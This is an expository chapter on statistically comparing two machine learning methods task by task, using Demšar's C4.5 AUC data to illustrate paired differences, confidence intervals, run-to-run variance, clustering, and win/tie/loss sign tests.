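# Comparing two learning methods task by task: bootstrap intervals, win/tie/loss counts and significance tests

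## What is being compared, and the statistics needed to follow

A benchmark in machine learning is a fixed collection of tasks on which researchers score competing methods. The tasks may be data sets, school subjects in an exam for language models, video games or programming problems. The usual evidence for a new learning method is a table with a row for each task and two columns of scores, one for the new method and one for an older rival. The new method usually scores much higher on some tasks, slightly higher on others and lower on a few. The reader has to judge whether it is better, by how much, and how easily a different set of tasks would have reversed that conclusion. Medical researchers face the same problem in trials where each patient tries two drugs, and many of the same statistical tools apply.

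### One score per method per task

A is the older method, B is the newer one, and N is the number of tasks. Each task contains many test examples, or items, and a method's score on the task summarises its performance over all of them, for instance as the percentage it gets right. Each task therefore has two scores, a for method A and b for method B. The paired difference d = b − a is positive when B does better. The whole analysis starts from these N differences.

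Subtracting the two methods' scores on each task removes whatever the scores have in common, such as the effect of the task's difficulty. Suppose A scores 90, 70 and 50 on three tasks, and B scores 92, 73 and 51. B's average is 72 and A's is 70, a lead that looks negligible beside scores that range over about 40 points. If we didn't know which scores came from the same task, we couldn't rule out that B had been tested on easier ones. Comparing the scores task by task shows that B is ahead by 2, 3 and 1 points. The 40-point range came from differences in difficulty between the tasks, and the subtraction removed it. The remaining variation is in how much B gains from task to task, which is the variation the comparison needs.

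Wang (2025) illustrates the value of pairing with exams in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. If A scored 50% on this year's exam and B scored 60% on last year's, B may only have had an easier exam. If both took the same exam, the 10-point difference is stronger evidence that B is better. Comparisons of learning methods keep this advantage only if the records link the two scores for each task, so a publication that reports only two averages loses it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats pairing as a property of the experiment that must be in place before anyone chooses a statistical test.

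### Fourteen real tasks

The running example comes from *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006), which many machine learning researchers have used as a guide to such comparisons. Both methods are versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees. A decision tree puts an example through a series of questions that lead to a leaf, which holds the prediction. The C4.5 setting m is the minimum number of training examples a leaf may hold. A low m allows very fine distinctions, some of which reflect chance patterns in the training data.

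Method A is C4.5 with m fixed at 0. For method B, Demšar let the program choose m from nine values between 0 and 50 by internal cross-validation. The program split the training examples into five parts, trained on four and scored on the fifth, repeated this until each part had been scored once, and kept the value of m that did best. The 14 tasks are data sets from the public UCI repository, each with two classes to tell apart.

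The score is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of positive cases a classifier catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging varies. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) interprets the area, for medical diagnosis, as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For example, if two positive cases are rated 0.9 and 0.4 and two negative cases are rated 0.6 and 0.2, the positive case has the higher rating in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

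| Task | A: C4.5, m = 0 | B: C4.5, m tuned | B − A, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult (sample) | 0.763 | 0.768 | +5 |
| breast cancer | 0.599 | 0.591 | −8 |
| breast cancer wisconsin | 0.954 | 0.971 | +17 |
| cmc | 0.628 | 0.661 | +33 |
| ionosphere | 0.882 | 0.888 | +6 |
| iris | 0.936 | 0.931 | −5 |
| liver disorders | 0.661 | 0.668 | +7 |
| lung cancer | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0 |
| lymphography | 0.775 | 0.838 | +63 |
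| mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| primary tumor | 0.940 | 0.962 | +22 |
| rheum | 0.619 | 0.666 | +47 |
| voting | 0.972 | 0.981 | +9 |
| wine | 0.957 | 0.978 | +21 |

The scores in each column range from below 0.6 to a perfect 1.000, but the differences all lie between −0.008 and +0.063. Method A scores 1.000 on the mushroom task, so B could not score higher.

### Standard error and confidence interval

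The average of the 14 differences is 0.0155. Another 14 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different average, and the standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. The standard error of an average of N differences is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √N. Here that is 0.0204/√14, or 0.0054, so the average gain is nearly three standard errors from zero.

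The same data show how much pairing can matter. Treat the two columns as if they came from unrelated sets of tasks, and the standard error of the difference between their averages is 0.060, eleven times as large. A gain of 0.0155 would then be about a quarter of one standard error, and nobody could tell it from nothing. To get down to 0.0054 without pairing, each method would need about 1,700 tasks. The reason is in the formula for the variance (the squared standard error) of the average difference:

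variance = [Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)] / N

Var(a) and Var(b) measure how much each method's scores vary from task to task. Cov(a, b), the covariance, measures how much the two methods' scores rise and fall together. An unpaired analysis omits the covariance term. If the two variances are equal, pairing lowers the variance by a fraction equal to the correlation between the scores. The reduction is half at a correlation of 0.5, and 99% in Demšar's data, where the correlation is 0.99.

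Most comparisons gain less from pairing than that one, in which A and B are the same program with one setting changed. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the standard error for comparing two typical language models of middling accuracy at about 6 percentage points unpaired and 4 paired. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026), which measured changes in accuracy when images are degraded, reports that pairing reduced the standard error by about 40% under digital corruption. In the most extreme condition, where scores on the degraded images hardly varied, the reduction was under 10%. The units in these two works are single items rather than tasks, but the algebra is the same, and pairing helps to the extent that the same units are hard for both sides.

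A 95% confidence interval is the mean difference plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. The multiple is 1.96 when N is large and 2.16 when N is 14, because so few tasks give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Here the interval is 0.0155 ± 0.0118, or 0.004 to 0.027. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if researchers kept computing such intervals in valid applications, 95% of them, on average, would contain the true value. This long-run share is called the coverage, and it is not the probability that the interval from 0.004 to 0.027 contains the true value. The multiplier 2.16 also assumes that the differences follow a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution, which is hard to confirm from 14 values. The bootstrap, which computes an interval by resampling the tasks, does not require this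 assumption.

### Null hypothesis and p-value

The null hypothesis is the claim a test is used to challenge, usually that the true difference is zero. In the running example, it is that C4.5 performs equally well with and without tuning of m. The hypothesized difference can also be a value other than zero, such as a true gain of 0.01.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed one, if that hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were true. Bland, in *Significance Tests*, a set of teaching notes, computes one for a 1963 trial in which 12 angina patients took the drug pronethalol for some weeks and a placebo for others. Eleven had fewer attacks on the drug and one had more. If the drug made no difference, each patient would be as likely to lean one way as the other, and the trial would behave like 12 tosses of a coin. Of the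 4,096 possible sequences of tosses, 26 give a split of 11 to 1 or more lopsided, so p = 26/4,096, or 0.006. (This is a sign test, which the section on wins and losses applies to learning methods.)

The 0.006 was calculated by assuming that the drug is useless, so it can't also be the probability that the drug is useless. Nor is it the probability that chance alone produced the result, an interpretation that Greenland and colleagues call "just as false". They add a warning that matters a lot for benchmark tables: a small p-value casts doubt on the whole set of assumptions together, including the assumption that nobody chose to report the result because its p-value was small.

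Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, a cut-off they are supposed to fix before seeing the data. Bland considers it a reasonable guideline but not an absolute boundary. A two-sided test at that cut-off normally agrees with the 95% interval calculated from the same standard error, so p is below 0.05 when the interval excludes zero, as the interval from 0.004 to 0.027 does.

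A two-sided test counts surprising results in both directions, which in the angina trial means 11 to 1 for the drug and 11 to 1 against it. A one-sided test counts only the direction the researcher hoped for, which halves p from 0.006 to 0.003. However, the researcher must then treat any result in the other direction, however strong, as "no difference". Bland advises using a two-sided test unless there is a good reason not to. This advice suits learning methods well because a new method can easily do harm, as when tuning m lowered the AUC on two of the 14 tasks.

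### The sample size is the number of tasks

In all these formulas N is 14, the number of tasks, however many items each task has. Demšar states that the sample size is the number of data sets, which can be as small as five and is usually well below 30. More items per task make each score more reliable, which matters because the analysis takes the scores as given. But tuning gained 0.063 on lymphography and lost 0.008 on breast cancer, and only more tasks, not more items per task, can show which of these results is typical.

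Pooling the items of all tasks into one large sample makes the standard error look tiny, but it treats related items as if they were independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of this mistake on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the grouping by passage made the standard error about three times as large.

Miller and Wang are right to count items, because they want to know how a model would do on more questions like those in one particular test. Finding out whether B beats A on further tasks requires counting tasks instead.

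### How the practice grew

Before Demšar's article, there was no settled way to compare learning methods across tasks. Demšar found 174 papers in the 1999 to 2003 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning that compared at least two classifiers by a performance score. Depending on the year, between 26% and 53% of them used any statistical procedure for the overall comparison. Most of those used t-tests, often running many without correcting for multiple comparisons. Counts of wins, ties and losses appeared in at most 9% of the papers in any year. Demšar advises caution with these figures because some papers described their methods poorly. For comparing two methods, the article recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size.

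Practice has since changed a great deal in at least one subfield. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, audited 71 studies of learning from data in which one class is rare. The share of studies that used no significance test fell from 64% among those published before 2010 to 17% among those published since 2021. The median benchmark grew from 6.5 data sets to 23 over the same period. They say this happened because Demšar had supplied a complete procedure, the KEEL software package implemented it, and reviewers came to expect it. However, they chose the studies largely for their prominence, so the percentages may make the subfield look better than it is.

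In machine learning on graphs (networks of linked points), *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) finds that 36.4% of papers reported standard deviations in 2017 and roughly 80% have done so since 2022. But a standard deviation beside each score describes that score and gives little information about how two methods compare across tasks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Those papers weren't presenting new methods, so the figure is not strictly comparable with Demšar's, but it gives little reason to think that statistical comparison had become a habit in language model research.

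### Four questions to keep apart

A table of paired differences raises four questions, and much confusion comes from answering one of them with a number that belongs to another.

The number of tasks B wins shows how often it is better, but not by how much. The average difference across tasks takes size into account. If B were ahead by 0.001 on 13 tasks and behind by 0.100 on the fourteenth, it would win on almost every task but be worse on average by 0.006.

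Standard errors, intervals and p-values show how certain a result is, and a small p-value does not imply a large gain. If the differences varied as much as Demšar's do, an average gain of only 0.001 over 10,000 tasks would be about five standard errors from zero. The gain would be real beyond reasonable doubt, but too small to matter for most purposes.

Demšar's 14 tasks are two-class data sets from one public collection, and the comparison covers one setting of one learner under one measure. The formulas generalize beyond these tasks by treating them as a random sample from some larger population of tasks. Whether that is a fair description depends on how the data sets were chosen, and the 14 differences can't be used to check this.

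## Designing the comparison: shared splits, repeated runs and the choice of tasks

Pairing removes whatever affects both methods equally. Anything that affects only one of them stays in the difference, and no later calculation can separate it from the effect of the method. Researchers therefore have to keep everything else the same for both methods from the start, and repeat enough of the experiment to see how much of the result is due to chance.

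### What must be the same for both methods

Suppose methods A and B are equally good, each getting 80% of items right, and someone scores them on two separate random sets of 200 items. Their scores will typically differ by about 4 percentage points, just because the items differ. That is more than the 2 to 3 points that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes as a common gain in comparisons of coding systems. This error is equally likely to help either method. Giving B more training examples is worse because it helps B every time. Evaluating both methods on the same random samples, as Demšar advises, removes both problems.

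Test material can also leak into one method's training. In *MINDFORGE*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model further on records of another model writing programs from scratch, then compared it with the original. They checked their training set against the benchmarks and found 17 test problems from software projects they had also trained on. The original model solved 11 of these and the retrained model solved 12, so the overlap can explain very little of the gain.

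Researchers should tune and score both methods with the same metric. On a task where 90% of cases are negative, a classifier that calls every case negative has an accuracy of 90% but an AUC of only 0.5. Someone who tunes A for accuracy and B for AUC, then compares them by AUC, may well find B better even if the two learners are identical. Demšar used AUC both to tune and to score C4.5, so the gain of 0.0155 may not hold for accuracy.

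Unequal tuning is harder to spot. In Demšar's data only B has a tuned setting, which is right because tuning is what the comparison tests. If B were instead a new learning algorithm, and its inventors had tuned it on every data set but left A at m = 0, the same gain could have come entirely from the tuning, and readers would have credited the algorithm. Demšar's tuning also used only training examples. If the program had kept whichever of the nine values scored best on the test items, B's result would have been the highest of nine test scores, which is partly due to luck.

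Extra attempts have the same effect. When scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs averages about 1.7 points above the method's true mean. A team that compares the best of five runs of B with a single run of A gives B that advantage on average. *LODESTAR* (2026), which introduces a way of selecting answers in question answering, avoids this by basing its significance tests on the median of three training runs.

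For language models, the evaluation protocol includes the prompt, the sampling settings and the scaffold, which is the program that lets a model read files, run commands and submit its work. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. With the researchers' own minimal scaffold, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems and DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4%. With R2E-Gym, a scaffold that DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it, Devstral-2 solved 34.9% and DeepSWE-preview 34.4%, so the gap shrank from 32 points to half a point. Comparing two models requires using the same scaffold for both, but the result is still specific to that scaffold.

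Published tables often leave the evaluation protocol unclear. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library for comparing models, to reanalyse a table of scores for nine language models. The table's source gives no information on whether all the scores came from the same evaluation set-up, and the library cannot correct for differences in set-up. Chen and colleagues ran both their model and the original with identical settings, the same scaffold and no internet access, but took most rival models' scores from a leaderboard and technical reports. Their gain over the original model therefore comes from a much better controlled comparison than their results against the rivals.

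### Where chance enters

Even with all this equal, a repeat of Demšar's experiment would not give the same 14 differences. It could have used other tasks, and within each task the training examples and test items are a sample from a larger supply. Training often uses random numbers, which in a neural network set the starting weights and the order of the examples. The search for good settings also depends partly on chance, and a language model usually samples its answers, so it may answer the same question differently next time.

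Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured several of these sources in five deep-learning case studies, from image classification to predicting which peptides bind to an immune-system protein. They varied one source at a time, with 200 training runs for each. Redrawing the data caused the most variance. In the classification studies, this variance was close to what a binomial formula predicts from the number of test items, so small test sets explained most of it. New starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance as redrawing the data, and a new order of examples or a repeat of the whole search for settings caused about as much as new starting weights. All this variation was similar in size to the improvements being published on those benchmarks.

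In simulations based on these case studies, comparing one run of each method gave false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the improvements large enough to matter. Averaging several runs helps, but less than one might expect if the runs share something, such as settings from a single search. Let V be the variance of one run and ρ the correlation between runs. The average of k runs then has

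variance = V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

which never falls below ρV, however large k is. With ρ = 0.5, any number of runs is worth at most two independent ones. That is about what Bouthillier and colleagues found when they changed only the starting weights, the most common practice at the time, and it was the best result for that practice in any of the five studies. Changing everything except the settings usually did much better. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, against 1,070 hours with a new search for every run.

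Later work on language models does not always rank the sources of noise in the same order. Wang separates prediction noise, which comes from sampling different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. In paired comparisons, prediction noise is usually larger. Which is larger depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same.

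Bjarnason and colleagues ran each combination of model, scaffold and temperature ten times. The gap between the best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across combinations. Results still varied at temperature 0, which should make a model deterministic. Small numerical differences in the computation can change an early word, and the agent then follows a different path.

Scores vary most between runs on benchmarks with few questions. *AIME'24* is a mathematics test with 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by about 3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 seeds each on this and two other mathematics tests, and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. By contrast, *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, found that almost 90% of its results varied by less than 1 point over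 three runs. Its two most variable benchmarks had only 100 and 180 questions.

Similar scores across repeated evaluations can make a comparison look more reliable than it is. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points over three seeds, but warns against using them to judge whether two models differ. Each run used the same items, so the standard deviations don't include variation due to the choice of items.

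Repeated evaluations of one trained model also leave out the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model from the same recipe with new seeds. The training variation was about twice the ±3.4 points expected from sampling 1,000 items, whereas Bouthillier and colleagues found sampling variation to be the larger of the two. In *LODESTAR*, repeating a training run with the same seed changed the average score over five data sets by 0.0010. Regrouping and reordering the training questions gave a standard deviation of 0.0054, still small compared with the average gain of 0.0191. Retraining a large language model several times is often too expensive, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation in scores over the last few saved states of a single training run as a cheaper estimate. The relative sizes of training and sampling variation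 clearly differ between settings, so figures from another study are a poor substitute for measuring them.

### The same tasks again, or new tasks?

Whether B would win again if someone repeated the runs on these same tasks is a separate question from whether B would win on new tasks of this kind. The two are easy to confuse, but a method can pass a test of one and fail a test of the other.

When the list of tasks is complete, only those tasks matter. Wang's examples include a driving theory test with published questions and a set of important open problems that someone wants solved. A company that runs the same ten forecasting jobs every night is in a similar position. But a claim that one learning method is better than another usually also covers data sets that nobody has tried yet.

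The difference between the two questions shows up in the variance. Let N be the number of tasks and R the number of runs per task. B's true gain varies from task to task with variance τ², and the measured difference on a given task varies from run to run with variance σ². If the runs are independent, the average difference has

variance over new runs of the same tasks = σ²/(NR)

variance over new tasks and new runs = τ²/N + σ²/(NR)

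More runs shrink σ²/(NR) towards zero but don't change τ²/N, which only more tasks can reduce. Miller and Wang apply the same decomposition to questions and sampled answers instead of tasks and runs. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and asking six times cuts it by five ninths. No number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds.

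### Ten tasks and five runs

The results below are invented, only to illustrate the arithmetic. They give B − A in percentage points for ten tasks with five runs each.

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | +5 | +6 | +4 | +7 | +6 |
| 2 | +5 | +7 | +3 | +6 | +4 | +5 |
| 3 | +4 | +1 | +5 | +6 | +4 | +4 |
| 4 | +1 | +4 | +3 | +4 | +3 | +3 |
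| 5 | +3 | 0 | +2 | +4 | +1 | +2 |
| 6 | +1 | +2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| 7 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +3 | −2 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | 0 | −3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 9 | −4 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| 10 | −3 | −5 | −2 | −4 | −1 | −3 |

The average gain is 1.5 points. For the same ten tasks, the uncertainty in that average depends on how much the results vary between runs within each task. The variance between runs is 2.5, so the standard error is √(2.5/50), or 0.22, and the 95% interval is about 1.0 to 2.0. B would almost certainly score higher on average if someone ran these tasks again.

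To estimate how much B would help on new tasks, we first average each row. The ten averages range from −3 to +6, with a standard deviation of 3.03. The standard error is 3.03/√10, or 0.96, and the interval runs from −0.7 to 3.7. A t-test on the averages gives p = 0.15. B clearly helps on some tasks and hurts on others, and ten tasks are too few to tell whether it would help on average across new ones.

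Treating all 50 differences as independent gives a standard error of 0.46, an interval from 0.6 to 2.4 and p = 0.002. This calculation is wrong for both questions. For the same tasks, it wrongly includes the variation between tasks. For new tasks, it counts each task five times, a mistake called pseudo-replication. The result is about the standard error that 50 different tasks with one run each would have given (0.47), but the experiment had only ten tasks.

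In the next experiment, adding tasks would help more than adding runs. After subtracting the run-to-run noise left in the averages, the variance between tasks, τ², is about 8.7. Even unlimited runs on these ten tasks would lower the standard error for new tasks only from 0.96 to 0.93. Twenty tasks with one run each would lower it to about 0.75, with 20 runs per method instead of 50. This advice changes if run-to-run noise is much larger than the variation between tasks, as it can be for language models on short tests.

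Cross-validation folds need the same treatment as runs. In ten-fold cross-validation, the training sets of any two folds share eight ninths of their examples, so the fold scores are related. Demšar uses such resampling only to get a reliable score for each data set, and takes the variance from the differences between data sets. Results on individual items should also be combined into the task's score.

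Chen and colleagues follow this procedure. In their benchmarks each task is a single programming problem. On four of them they ran both models three times, averaged the three outcomes for each problem, and tested the paired averages. On SWE-bench Pro this gave 731 pairs rather than 2,193. They ran the longer benchmarks only once because of the cost. A test across problems is still valid with a single run per problem, though less sensitive, because independent run-to-run noise is already part of the variation in the paired differences.

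However, they report training with only one seed. Luck in that training affects the model's results on every problem, so it barely shows in the differences between problems. Their tests therefore provide good evidence about this trained model, but weaker evidence about what the training recipe would produce if run again. A similar problem could arise in the invented example. If each run there were one trained model scored on all ten tasks, the analysis for the same tasks should use the five run averages, which are 1.2, 1.4, 1.1, 2.3 and 1.5. The standard error would hardly change, from 0.22 to 0.21, but with only five values the interval would widen, running from 0.9 to 2.1.

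### Choosing the tasks, and tasks that belong together

If the claim concerns new tasks, researchers should say what kind of task they mean and choose representative tasks before seeing any scores. Choosing afterwards creates a selection problem, discussed in a later section. Bouthillier and colleagues noted that machine learning papers typically used as few as three to five data sets. With four tasks as variable as those in the invented example, the 95% interval would extend almost 5 points either side of the average, compared with about 2 for ten tasks. Each task in a small set also has a large effect on the average. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a run in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, a lead that included an advantage of 0.300 on a single task.

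A longer list helps less if its tasks are related. Researchers sometimes cut several tasks out of one data set, for example by predicting different columns of the same table, or count each subject of one exam as a task. If B happens to suit that data set, it will probably gain on all the tasks cut from it. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. Miller's correction adds a term for each pair of units in the same cluster. Applied to differences between tasks, it reads

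clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/N²) × sum of (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄)

where d̄ is the average difference and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different tasks i and j from the same cluster. If tasks in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the variance grows. If differences within a cluster are unrelated, the extra terms roughly cancel.

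The variance of the mean difference grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ when tasks come in clusters of m and the differences within a cluster have correlation ρ. Suppose 12 tasks come from four data sets, three from each, and ρ is 0.5. The factor is 2, so the 12 tasks give as much information as six independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would give only as much as four, one for each data set.

The effect of clustering on the standard error varies widely between tests. Besides the threefold increase on DROP, Miller reports that the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, it was only 1.10 times as large. These ratios are for a single model's average score. Clustering can affect the difference between two models' scores differently, because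 the difficulty of a passage that is hard for both largely cancels out.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows this cancellation with six language models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 14 subjects. It uses a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each level of grouping. With a term for the subject only, the standard error of the difference between two language models was 1.57 points, close to the unpaired value. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 1.30, almost the same as the 1.28 from a simple paired analysis. Most of the benefit of pairing therefore came from matching individual questions. A hard subject lowers all six models' scores, so adjusting for subject does little to show which model is better.

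The choice of subjects still matters. The statistical model Mandujano Reyes fitted assumes that the gap between two language models is the same in every subject, apart from noise, so its standard error of 1.30 applies only to new questions from the same 14 subjects. If one language model is better at law and the other at physics, a different choice of subjects could change the result, and the standard error does not account for this. To estimate how the language models would compare in new subjects, an analyst would treat each subject as a task, calculate the difference within each, and analyze those 14 differences (N = 14).

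Several tasks cut from one data set can be reduced in the same way, by averaging their differences into a single value. This is crude, but it is safer than Miller's formula when there are only a handful of clusters, because the formula then has too little data to estimate the extra variance well. With more clusters, an analyst can keep the tasks separate and use the formula, or resample whole clusters in a bootstrap, as Chandrahas's library does.

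## Counting wins, ties and losses

The simplest way to summarise a column of paired differences is to count their signs. B wins a task when the difference is positive, loses it when negative, and ties when the scores are equal. In Demšar's data, tuning m gives B ten wins, two ties (lung cancer and mushroom) and two losses (breast cancer and iris). Researchers usually write this as 10/2/2, but some tables put losses before ties, so the order needs a label.

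### What the count measures

The share of tasks that B wins estimates how likely B is to do better than A on another task of the same kind. It depends only on which method does better on each task, so it can include both tasks scored by accuracy and tasks scored by forecasting error, although averaging those scores would make no sense. Replacing accuracies with error rates or taking logarithms doesn't change the count either. Demšar lists this among the merits of the sign test, which is based on these counts. The test requires independent data sets, but not comparable scores or normally distributed differences.

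The count ignores the size of the differences, so gains of 0.063 on lymphography and 0.005 on adult each add one win. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) describes a method with a 90% chance of a trivial loss and a 10% chance of a major gain. Many people would choose this method even though it loses nine tasks in ten.

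### Where ties come from

Accuracy on a small test set can take only a few values. With 20 test items, accuracy moves in steps of 5 percentage points, so a smaller difference in ability between the two methods appears as either a tie or a full step.

Two equally good methods tie more often when there are fewer items that exactly one of them gets right. If there are 4 such items, the methods tie when each gets two of them, which has probability 6/16, or 38%. With 64 such items, the probability is about 10%. Larger test sets usually contain more of these items, so ties are less common. Two methods that share most of their parts make many of the same mistakes, so they have fewer of these items and tie more often.

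This probably explains the unusually high number of ties between two time-series classifiers, which are programs that label a sequence of measurements such as a heart trace. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compared five such classifiers on 108 data sets from a public archive. H-InceptionTime beat InceptionTime on 51 data sets, tied on 21 and lost on 36. The other nine pairs tied on only 3 to 12. Small test sets and easy tasks would produce ties for every pair, so the excess probably comes from what these two have in common. According to *Bake off redux* (2023), a review of time-series classifiers, both combine five neural networks. H-InceptionTime adds hand-designed filters for rising trends, falling trends and peaks alongside the first module of each network. But ROCKET and its variant MultiROCKET tied on only 10 data sets, so related methods do not always tie this often.

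Easy tasks produce ties at the ceiling, as when both versions of C4.5 reach an AUC of 1.000 on mushroom. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*. The paper compares CAR, a system in which language models develop research ideas, with five other AI entries and a human reference on ten biomedical prediction tasks from the benchmark BioXArena. In one task, the answers could be inferred from one column of the data, and five of the seven entries scored 1.000. The researchers excluded that task, which would have added ten tied pairs to the six on the other nine tasks.

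Ties can also come from the way a benchmark scores failures. On a second benchmark, FML-bench-Lite, Yu and colleagues scored systems by how much they improved a baseline program on eight machine learning research tasks, and set every negative improvement to zero. Three systems tied at 0.000 on one task, though some may have done worse than others. In *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) give a model that crashes or runs out of time the score of a simple baseline, so each of these failures counts as a tie when the model is compared with that baseline. In Demšar's comparison, the nine values of m that the program could choose included 0, the value A used, so B may have been identical to A on some tasks.

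Rounding can also produce ties. Yu and colleagues round all scores to three decimals before comparing them because the rival systems' published scores have only three. Extra digits in their own results would turn some ties into wins or losses that the published scores are not precise enough to support. After rounding, there were 4 ties among 168 pairs of scores on FML-bench-Lite and 6 among 189 on BioXArena.

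Coarser rounding can turn a larger gain into a tie while still counting a smaller one as a win. Rounding the AUCs in the 14-task example to two decimals leaves the count at 10/2/2, but rounding them to one decimal changes it to 3/11/0. The gain of 0.063 on lymphography becomes a tie because 0.775 and 0.838 both round to 0.8. The gain of 0.022 on primary tumor still counts as a win because 0.940 rounds to 0.9 and 0.962 rounds to 1.0.

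### The sign test

The null hypothesis of the sign test is that B is as likely to win a task as to lose it. Leave ties aside for the moment, and let n be the number of tasks with a winner. If the null hypothesis is true and the tasks are independent, all 2ⁿ sequences of wins and losses are equally likely. The number of sequences with exactly k wins is C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k tasks out of n, so

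P(k wins) = C(n, k) / 2ⁿ

Let W be the number of wins, L the number of losses and h the larger of the two. The two-sided p-value is twice the probability of h or more wins (or 1, if doubling gives more than 1):

p = 2 × [C(n, h) + C(n, h + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

With 10 wins and 2 losses, n is 12 and the sum in brackets is 66 + 12 + 1 = 79. The p-value is 2 × 79/4,096, or 0.039.

Each task contributes a variance of 1/4 to the number of wins, so the count has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. For large n its distribution is close to normal. Demšar splits ties equally between the methods, so that all N tasks enter the test, and calls B significantly better at the 5% level if its wins reach

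N/2 + 1.96·√N/2

or, as a quick rule, N/2 + √N.

The normal approximation is too lenient when there are few tasks. Splitting the two ties in the 14-task example gives B 11 wins out of 14. Demšar calls this significant because the article's table of critical values lists 11 wins for 14 data sets, based on the approximate threshold of 7 + 3.67 = 10.67. But the exact p-value is 2 × 470/16,384, or 0.057, and B would need 12 wins to get below 0.05. The error arises because the normal curve is continuous, while wins are whole numbers. Starting the tail at 11 gives p = 0.033, but the usual correction is to start it at 10.5, which gives p = 0.061.

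The table covers 5 to 25 data sets, and 10 of its 21 entries for the 5% level have an exact p-value above 0.05. The largest is 0.096, for 13 wins out of 18. For five data sets the table lists five wins, but that gives p = 0.0625, so a two-sided sign test on five tasks cannot reach the 5% level. Statistical software computes the exact value in one line of code, so there is little reason to use the approximation on a small benchmark.

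The exact test is valid but has low power. Suppose B wins 70% of all tasks of some kind. A study of 14 such tasks has only a 16% chance of producing the 12 wins needed for significance. Raising the chance of a significant result to 80% would take about 50 tasks.

### Dropping ties, splitting them or reporting them

In the 14-task example, whether the result is significant depends on how the two tied tasks are counted. Dropping them leaves 10 wins and 2 losses, with p = 0.039. Counting one as a win and the other as a loss gives 11 wins and 3 losses, with p = 0.057.

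The argument for dropping ties is that they carry no information about whether wins are more common than losses. Dey, Manjourides and Randles (2019), in *On Zeroes in Sign and Signed Rank Tests*, agree that this is right when the question is which direction of change is more common. Splitting is an old proposal, which Bian, McAleer and Wong (2010), in *A Trinomial Test for Paired Data When There are Many Ties*, trace to Dixon and Mood in 1946. It makes the test less powerful, and many textbooks therefore drop ties. The formulas show why. If T is the number of ties, splitting gives B a total of W + T/2 wins, which exceeds N/2 by (W − L)/2. In units of the standard deviation, the results are

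splitting: z = (W − L)/√N

dropping: z = (W − L)/√(W + L)

Splitting ties divides the same lead by a larger number than dropping them does. That number, √N/2, is too large because it is the standard deviation for N coin tosses, while a split tie always contributes exactly half a win and so adds no variation. For H-InceptionTime, z is 1.44 with splitting and 1.61 with dropping, and the exact p-values are about 0.18 and 0.13. Dropping ties is better in theory if the question is whether wins outnumber losses. It gives the statistic of Putter's test, which Krauth (1973), in *An Asymptotic UMP Sign Test in the Presence of Ties*, proved to be the most powerful one-sided test in large samples.

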